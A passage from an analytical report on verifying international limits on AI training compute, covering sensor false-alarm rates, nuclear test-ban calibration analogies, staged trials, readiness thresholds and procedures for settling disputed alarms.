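Repairs give a host opportunities to tamper. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many failures needed a repair by the vendor. If that rate applied to the 12,500 servers of a frontier cluster, 250 to 625 would fail each month. Technicians might open ten or twenty servers a day, each time breaking the verifier's seals for a legitimate reason. In an 18-month pilot with two servers, the organisers could expect only one or two repairs. They should therefore stage extra repairs and have the red team use some of them to tamper with the sensors.

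### Reducing the number of alarms

A large violation has to use many chips, so the verifier can look for alarms that occur together. At 11,400 false alarms an hour, about 32 chips would raise one every ten seconds. If the chips err independently, 60 or more would raise one within the same ten seconds only about once a month. Hidden training that started on 1,000 chips at once would raise far more than 60 alarms. The verifier could ignore single alarms and respond only to groups of 60 or more.

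A host could evade this rule by starting its chips a few at a time, so the verifier would also need to count the chips that stay in alarm. Innocent events can also cause false alarms on many chips at once. For example, a software update that reached 10,000 chips and caused a false alarm on 1% of them would produce 100 alarms together.

The verifier could also reduce false alarms by requiring suspicious behaviour to persist for longer than Kimpson's monitor required. This would remove more brief glitches but would do little about network congestion, which slows a cluster for 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL*. Nobody appears to have tested whether a current sensor would mistake congested work for a violation. If it did, and the durations followed an exponential distribution, 43% of congestion episodes would still raise an alarm after a one-hour wait, and 1.6% after a five-hour wait.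 The verifier cannot wait five hours, because a host using the whole cluster could complete a run at MIRI's limit in under three hours.

The verifier can also send each alarm to further checks, such as a comparison with network records or a rerun of the declared work. Three checks in a row that each dismissed 199 of every 200 false alarms would together give the 8-million-fold reduction. The first would have to run automatically to keep up with 11,400 alarms an hour. If each check kept 95% of the real violations that reached it, 86% would remain after all three.

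Shared causes limit this reduction. Suppose a share *c* of false alarms, such as those from undeclared maintenance jobs, fool every check. If the monitor raises *R* false alarms an hour and the three checks pass shares *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ of the others, the number that survive is

*R* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃).

Even if *c* is only 1%, about 114 false alarms an hour remain, no matter how well the checks clear the rest. Having the host declare its maintenance jobs would reduce that number, but adding a fourth check of the same kind would not.

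A small pilot may not reveal a correlation that matters enormously in a cluster. If the errors of any two chips have a correlation *ρ*, averaging *N* chips is only as good as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, sixteen chips are worth about 14 independent chips, so the organisers would probably notice nothing. The 100,000 chips of the full cluster would be worth only about 100.

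Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms in a real building, unlike those in their simulation, could be correlated for weeks. They suggest keeping a list of each building's benign signals, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. Compiling the list would require access to the hardware, and a host that knew the list could adjust its training to resemble a signal on it.

Meta has tested software that diagnoses faults automatically. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in training jobs that each used hundreds of GPUs, and the software identified the responsible server in 97.8% of cases. At 80 failures a day, it would fail to identify the server in fewer than two. But the software relies on data from the host's software, so a verifier would have to protect that data from tampering, and a trial would have to include faults that the host had faked.

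### One measured explosion at each test site

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried monitoring nuclear tests with both an accurate instrument that works only at close range and distant instruments that can cover every test but need calibration. Inspectors at a data centre face a similar choice between checking a few chips in detail and metering the whole building's power.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. The strength of these waves depends on the rock as well as the explosion, so the same bomb gives different readings at different test sites. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, gives the accuracy of the seismic estimates at 95% confidence:

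| Seismic method | Uncertainty | Likely estimates for a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| The method in use, by the State Department's figure | Factor of 2 | 75–300 kilotons |
| Best available, site not calibrated | Factor of 1.5–1.6 | About 94–240 kilotons, at 1.6 |
| Best available, site calibrated | Factor of 1.3 | About 115–195 kilotons |

When yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test had one chance in 40 of appearing to comply. Lamb puts the chance that two such tests would both appear to comply at one in 1,600, which holds only if the errors are independent. If analysts had misjudged the rock at the Soviet site, both estimates would have been wrong in the same direction.

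The Reagan administration considered distant seismic readings too inaccurate and wanted to measure Soviet tests on site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, used a cable buried near the bomb to measure the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a larger explosion. US officials claimed the method was accurate to within about 30%, roughly the same as Lamb's figure for seismic readings from a calibrated site.

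In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country used shock-wave methods to measure one explosion at the other's test site, and seismologists recorded both explosions. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) uses records from four stations within 750 km of the Soviet test to estimate its size at 118 kilotons. The estimate relies on a formula from the Nevada test site, so it assumes that the rock at both sites carries the waves in the same way. A measurement at the explosion itself could test that assumption.

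The calibration works as follows. Seismologists relate the magnitude *m* of the waves to the size of the explosion *Y* by a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *a* depends strongly on the site and *b* is about 0.8. If analysts have *a* wrong by 0.2, every estimate for that site is wrong by a factor of about 1.8. One explosion of known size is enough to correct *a*, which improves the estimates for all the other tests there.

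*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the American dispute over whether seismology was good enough. Some advocates of on-site measurement told Congress that shock-wave methods were direct and free of systematic error. Lamb rejected both claims because these methods also depend on a model of the surrounding rock. His figures suggest that calibration would remove most of the advantage of measuring every test on site.

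One explosion per site could correct *a* but not *b*, and it could not show how much the readings varied from one test to the next. That variation also makes the calibration less certain. If single readings scatter by a factor of 1.3, calibrating on one explosion gives later estimates an uncertainty of a factor of about 1.45, even if that explosion's size is known exactly. Calibrating on ten would reduce it to about 1.32. The rock can also differ within a test site. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) used recordings of 96 presumed explosions at the Soviet site, and the experiment measured one of them.

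The experiment was even weaker evidence of CORRTEX's own accuracy. A method with an uncertainty of a factor of two would come within 30% of the right answer more than half the time, so one good result could not show that CORRTEX was much better than that. The experiment did give both countries practice working at each other's test sites. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements.

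In a data centre, the power equipment between the chips and the meter can obscure the repeating power pattern that training produces. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, equipment that suppressed a narrow band of frequencies near that of the training cycle could cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to about half. A battery that smoothed the load for the electricity grid could hide the cycle completely, unless the verifier placed a meter between the battery and the chips.

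Verifiers could calibrate each hall's meter by running known training jobs there, with current sensors on some of the chips. They should run jobs of several sizes, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips, and repeat each one, because a single job would have the same limits as a single explosion. They would also need to recalibrate the meter whenever the host changed the power equipment.

### A ladder of trials

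A programme can move from a pilot to a frontier cluster in steps, with a prediction before each one:

| Trial | Chips | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 8 | Basic error rates of the instruments |
| Rack | 32 | Servers that share power and cooling |
| Hall | 10,000 | Several customers, daily repairs, the building's power equipment |
| Site | 100,000 | Traffic between buildings, one control room for all the alarms |

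Before each trial, the organisers would write down the result they expect, with a range, and publish a hash of the document. They should make separate predictions for detection, false alarms, leakage, burden and time to result, since a method can scale well on one measure and badly on another.

Suppose a server of eight chips raises six false alarms in 30 days, after any filtering. A rack has four times as many chips, so the organisers expect 24. Six alarms are too few for a precise forecast, and the 95% range for the rack is 7 to 55:

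| Trial, 30 days | Predicted false alarms | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Server | None made | 6 |
| Rack | 7–55 | 26 |
| Hall | 5,500–11,300 | 30,000 |

The rack's result falls within its range, and together the two trials give a rate of about one alarm per 900 chip-hours. The hall then raises nearly four times as many alarms as that rate implies. The rate per chip is clearly not constant, and the organisers have no good basis for forecasting the whole site's alarms.

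The organisers have to find out why the hall's rate was higher before they use it in the formula, because whatever raised the rate between the rack and the hall might raise it again between the hall and the site. If the extra alarms came from repairs, for example, the organisers could model repairs separately, make a new prediction and test it in a second hall. Testing the new model only in the first hall would prove little, because they built it to fit that hall's results.

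The prediction for the rack succeeded, but its range was so wide that the result would have fallen within it even if the rate per chip had doubled. The organisers should run each trial long enough that any important change would fall outside the predicted range. They should also seed violations in every trial, because false alarms could scale as predicted while detection got worse.

At Meta, setting up connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. If the time had grown in proportion to the number of GPUs, it would have been about 104 seconds.

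Meta had more success with simulation. Before its large cluster was ready, its engineers simulated a 100,000-GPU training job on ordinary processors, skipping most of the calculations. They found that one step, in which groups of GPUs agree on which of them are working, would take nine seconds. They reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the step later took the same time on the real cluster.

Verifiers could use the same approach to test a control room with simulated alarms from 12,500 servers before anyone fits a sensor. The test would cheaply show whether the software and the inspectors can keep up when thousands of alarms arrive at once. Meta's simulation could not reveal faults in code that runs on the GPUs, and simulated alarms would likewise leave the sensors untested. The organisers would still need the hall trial to find out how the sensors behave among real customers and repairs.

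## Standards for calling a method ready

A programme that works up from one server to a full site will produce error rates at every step. Engineers can report that a method catches 90% of violations of a certain size within a week, but whether that is enough depends on how much harm a missed violation would do and how much risk a government will accept.

Governments have bargained over such figures before. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The number mattered because seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the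 treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

US Secretary of Defense Harold Brown defined *adequate verification* in 1979, during Senate hearings on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. Verification was adequate if the United States could identify any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond, even if smaller violations might go unnoticed.

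The Reagan administration preferred the word *effective*, which it presented as a stricter standard. In 1988 Paul Nitze, who had campaigned against SALT II, explained the term to senators considering the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. He said verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Brown's test was nearly the same. The bigger difference was between the treaties, since the INF Treaty allowed on-site inspections and SALT II relied on satellites and other distant sensors. In 1992 James Baker, the Secretary of State, added that verification should reveal patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk. This matters for AI because a host can split one large training run into many small ones.

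Neither definition contains a probability, and both make the standard depend on how fast the other side can respond. Suppose a secret programme needs 12 months to produce a dangerous model, and inspectors need 10 months to find the programme. Their method meets the standard if their government can respond within a month, but not if it needs six. A government can therefore make a method adequate by preparing its response in advance, without improving any instrument.

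"Militarily significant" is harder to define for AI than it was for missiles. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few dozen hidden missiles would barely have changed the balance of power. But one hidden training run might change it if a large enough lead in AI gives whoever holds it a lasting and decisive advantage, as Daley thinks possible.

### Readiness levels

NASA rates technologies on nine *readiness levels*, from basic principles (level 1) to a system proven in real missions (level 9). At level 4 the components work together in a laboratory, and at level 7 a prototype works in its operational environment. Kimpson's current monitor is roughly at level 4. Lucid's project would bring its equipment to about level 6 or 7 if everything worked.

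The scale suits spacecraft, but a verification method has to work against an opponent who looks for weaknesses in its design, and its rating can change completely with that opponent's skill. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage on a four-point readiness scale. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production, but when Ansari assessed the mechanisms against different kinds of adversary, none was adequate against a highly capable state running the system. A second rater checked a random subset of the readiness ratings, and agreement was fairly good, at 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This suggests that the readiness scale is reasonably clear, though two raters can share the same mistaken view.

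Amodo's Verification SITREP, a progress report on the components of recomputation, uses grades based on a schedule. According to Lucid Computing, the algorithms have made significant progress, but the SITREP grades four other parts as not on track:

- security of the machines that repeat the work
- reporting of the results
- assurance that the taps are properly installed
- physical security and audits.

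Red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Lucid has a reason to emphasize these gaps, since it is building a testbed to close some of them. The pattern is still plausible, because a small team can improve an algorithm on its own, while the lagging parts need buildings, guards and a willing host.

A schedule grade is easy to misread because it doesn't measure how close a component is to use. A component can be on schedule and still be years away. A more useful entry would give the measured error rate, the strongest opponent the component has been tested against, and the size of the test site.

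### From a year's delay to a threshold

A policy goal can supply the figure that readiness levels lack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* asks how good inference-only checks would have to be to slow training substantially if governments had to introduce them quickly. The essay concludes that any one of these measures would probably work for at least a year:

- proofs that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computing at monitored sites
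- memory wipes every few minutes
- reruns accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of the output traffic for hidden data.

For the proofs, the verifier would rerun a sample of the declared work, measure the computing or memory it needed, and compare the total with the site's capacity. The one-year figure is a guess at how long developers would take to invent training methods that cope with the restrictions. Installing the measures might take another year, so governments would have about two years in total to build something sturdier, such as security features inside the chips.

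The 95% threshold is based on the assumption that 5% of the host's computing is in secret data centres. If less than 5% of the computing at declared sites is unexplained, cheating there adds little to what the host can already do in secret. Nobody knows the true share of hidden computing. According to the essay, past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets had a median error of 15%, and chips should be easier to count than missiles.

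The threshold for wipes assumes a data limit of 100 kilobytes a second on each rack. At that rate, loading a forbidden 3-gigabyte model would take about eight hours, so a wipe every few minutes would always interrupt it.

Existing equipment falls well short of two of the thresholds. If a site wiped its memory after every five minutes of work and accepted losing a tenth of its time, each wipe could take only about 33 seconds. Amodo Design estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes, nearly 80 times as long. Recomputation prototypes leave about 1% of the traffic open to hidden data, 100 times the threshold. The essay first called it an open question whether anyone could build such measures quickly, but a later note in it gives a more optimistic assessment, particularly of recomputation and memory-based proofs.

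A simple model shows how such a threshold follows from a goal. Say that a forbidden training run would take 36 days on all the host's chips, and the parties want it to take at least 360. The host must then have no more than 10% of its computing available for hidden work. If *h* is the share of its computing at secret sites, and *e* is the unexplained share at declared sites, the total available is

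*h* + (1 − *h*)*e*.

With *h* at 5%, the total stays within 10% only if *e* is below about 5.3%, so declared sites have to account for at least about 94.7% of their computing. This is close to the essay's 95%, but the essay reached its figure by different reasoning, and the 36 days are invented.

Better algorithms reduce the computing that the run needs, which tightens the threshold:

| Fall in computing needed | Most the host can have available | Share that declared sites must account for |
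|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 94.7% |
| 1.25 times | 8% | 96.8% |
| 1.5 times | 6.7% | 98.2% |
| 2 times | 5% | 100% |
| 3 times | 3.3% | No share is enough |

Once the computing needed for the run halves, the secret sites alone could finish it in 360 days, and even perfect checks at declared sites could not make it take longer. That point comes after about eight months if the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, four months if it falls by a factor of 10, and two months if it falls by a factor of 60. The model is too pessimistic in assuming that scattered secret sites train as efficiently as one large site.

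The result depends just as heavily on *h*, the hidden share of the host's computing. If *h* is only 1%, declared sites need to account for 91%. If *h* is more than 10%, no threshold meets the goal, even on the first day. Improving the estimate of *h* could therefore help more than improving the instrument.

The threshold for wipes goes out of date differently, because it depends on how much data the host has to load. Eight hours is about 100 times as long as five minutes, so new methods would have to shrink the data about 100-fold to eliminate the margin. Rapid AI-driven research might achieve that, and the essay does not claim that its thresholds would hold in that case. A method that passes should therefore have both a retest date and a condition that triggers retesting, such as a halving of the computing needed.

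A threshold can also exaggerate a small difference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that extra auditing could limit the error in companies' reports of their computing use to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. In the model, leaving 6% unexplained at declared sites instead of 5% shortens the run from 369 days to 336. That difference of about a month is enough for one figure to pass and the other to fail.

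### Which claim to test first

These thresholds all concern the claim that a site runs only inference, and specialists disagree about whether that claim should be verified first. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Lui says that the plan would verify inference-only claims first and permitted training later, and that people who work on verification are increasingly interested in this order. She warns against placing all or most technical and political bets on inference-only checks, but she does not call them useless or recommend going straight to training.

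There are good technical reasons to start with inference. Verifiers can already check inference by rerunning it, while training often cannot be repeated exactly. Because any training is a violation, they also don't have to measure how much took place.

The bet is politically riskier because the claim is useful only if governments agree to halt training at the monitored sites. If they accept only a cap, some of the work will not apply. Kimpson's monitor, for example, would signal an alarm throughout every permitted training run without showing whether the run had exceeded the cap.

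Training and inference are also hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new capabilities from more computing during inference, without another training run, so a halt to training would not stop AI capabilities from growing.

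Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2040*, has since proposed a different first step that does not require a halt. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips would need this information. In an illustration by Dean and Larsen, a company that slows down cuts the share of its computing it uses to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. Testing whether auditors can check a claim like this would mean planting misreported research among honest records, which is different from hiding training among inference.

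Amodo Design has asked companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools serve several claims and others only one. Until they answer, a programme could spend most of its early money on taps, secure records and checks on installation, which every version needs. It could test the inference-only claim first but reserve perhaps a quarter of its seeded violations for a training limit. In those tests, the host would declare the size of a training run and secretly make it 20% or 100% larger. Governments would then learn whether the verifier could check a training limit, before they had negotiated an agreement that depended on one.

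### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley doubts that better instruments will necessarily make agreement more likely. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a verifier might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. The same information could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing and which sites serve its military. Fearing this, the host country restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more access and makes the host more fearful.

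Better analysis speeds up this cycle because it extracts more from the same data. Even a series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The host also has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data using AI systems built a few years later.

The debate over a nuclear test ban followed a similar course. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how practical this is depends on the rock, the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a state caught trying. Measurements could narrow the range of assumptions, but each side still had to judge how much risk to accept.

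Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic, because cryptography can give a verifier an answer without revealing the secret data behind it. Both sides inspect a program, the host runs it on private data, and the verifier learns only the result and that the program ran correctly. An advantage over human inspection is that people can check every byte of a program, whereas an inspector cannot promise to forget what he saw. The non-profit OpenMined has demonstrated the approach with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, using data that each party wanted to keep private.

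Harack's method would probably weaken the cycle that Daley describes, but it leaves two parts of it in place. Today's confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, was not built to withstand a great power, and Harack says it might be foolhardy to trust it with state secrets. He suggests adding a secure data centre that both sides oversee, but nobody has built one yet. The permitted answers also reveal information, however well the cryptography works. If a host truthfully confirms every month that it used less than its full training allowance, a rival learns something about its plans. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and wants technical bodies to test how much a rival could learn by combining repeated answers with other sources.

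AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for such tools. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs and code. If both governments would tolerate that exposure, verification could begin much sooner. Whether a method is ready therefore depends partly on how many secrets the parties will give up. To decide that, they would need evidence like the 1967 curve of accuracy against disclosure.

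### A minimum for every measure

A single combined score could hide a failure that no party would accept, although it would make methods easy to rank. Suppose two methods are each marked out of 100 on detection, false alarms, leakage, burden, cost and time. One scores 70 on everything, and the other scores 95 on five measures but 5 on leakage. The second ranks higher, with an average of 80, even though it exposes nearly all the host's secrets. Giving leakage more weight would lower its score, but enough extra detection could still make up for the leak. The score would then offset the host's loss from leakage with the verifier's gain from detection, without the host's consent.

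If each measure has a minimum, the second method fails. The parties can still weigh the measures against each other when choosing among the methods that pass.

A trial can pass a method that falls short of the minimum or fail one that meets it. If the minimum for detection is 90%, the method that caught 36 of 40 violations in the first invented trial would pass, although its true rate could be as low as 77%. A stricter rule would require 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, which means at most two misses in 61 violations. Under that rule, a method that truly catches 95% of violations would fail about 59% of the time. The organisers have to choose which mistake they would rather risk, and seeding more violations makes both less likely.

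A method is less likely to meet several minimums than any one of them. If a good method has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 53% chance of passing all six. If its chance on each test is 98%, the chance of passing all six rises to 89%.

Each minimum also gives opponents of the agreement another figure they can try to raise. To counter this, Daley proposes agreeing in advance on the kinds of cheating to test, disclosing who pays for the tests, having others repeat them, and basing any new demand for access on tested evidence. A panel that both sides trust could report the error rates and their uncertainty. The governments would set the minimums before seeing the results and would have to explain any later change publicly.

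### Settling an alarm

A method can pass its detection tests and still fail in use if nobody can agree whether an alarm means cheating or a malfunction. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for tests to identify common false alarms and their causes, and for an agreed procedure for deciding who or what was responsible for an alarm. It cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

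Someone also has to start the procedure, and AMC Insights (2026) observes that states have tended not to request challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful patron. It proposes that certain anomalies in computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would remove a political obstacle but give false alarms greater consequences. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, of which 10 were false, inspectors would visit 29 sites, 20 of them run by honest hosts.

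Organisers can test the procedure by giving it alarms whose causes they know. Teams representing the host and the verifier would receive only the evidence that a real dispute would produce. The following results are invented:

| True cause of the alarm | Both sides agree it was a fault | Both sides agree it was a violation | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software fault (30) | 24 | 1 | 5 |
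| Seeded violation (30) | 6 | 15 | 9 |

If the instruments catch 90% of violations and the procedure confirms half of those, only 45% of violations end in a finding that both sides accept. A minimum for detection should apply to the share of violations confirmed as well as the share caught. The host's team needs instructions to protect its interests, including by blaming real violations on faults, or the trial will overstate how easily the two sides can agree.

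The nine violations that ended without agreement show why the rules need a default. If nothing happens while a dispute stays open, a guilty host can avoid consequences by keeping it open. The default could be more frequent inspections, one of the graduated consequences that Daley suggests. It should be mild enough for the five honest hosts in the same column to bear.

The time spent on the dispute also counts against the deadline in Brown's and Nitze's definitions. If a secret run takes 360 days and other governments need 90 days to respond, the verifier has 270 days to detect it and settle the alarm. A 36-day run would finish before those governments could respond. Daley notes that a finding made after the host has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. For short runs, the parties would need an interim measure, such as suspending the disputed work while they investigate.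 Suspending 1,000 chips for 48 hours would cost an honest host about $96,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so 20 false alarms a year would cost nearly $2 million. A trial can measure how often false alarms would occur, and the parties can agree beforehand who pays for them.
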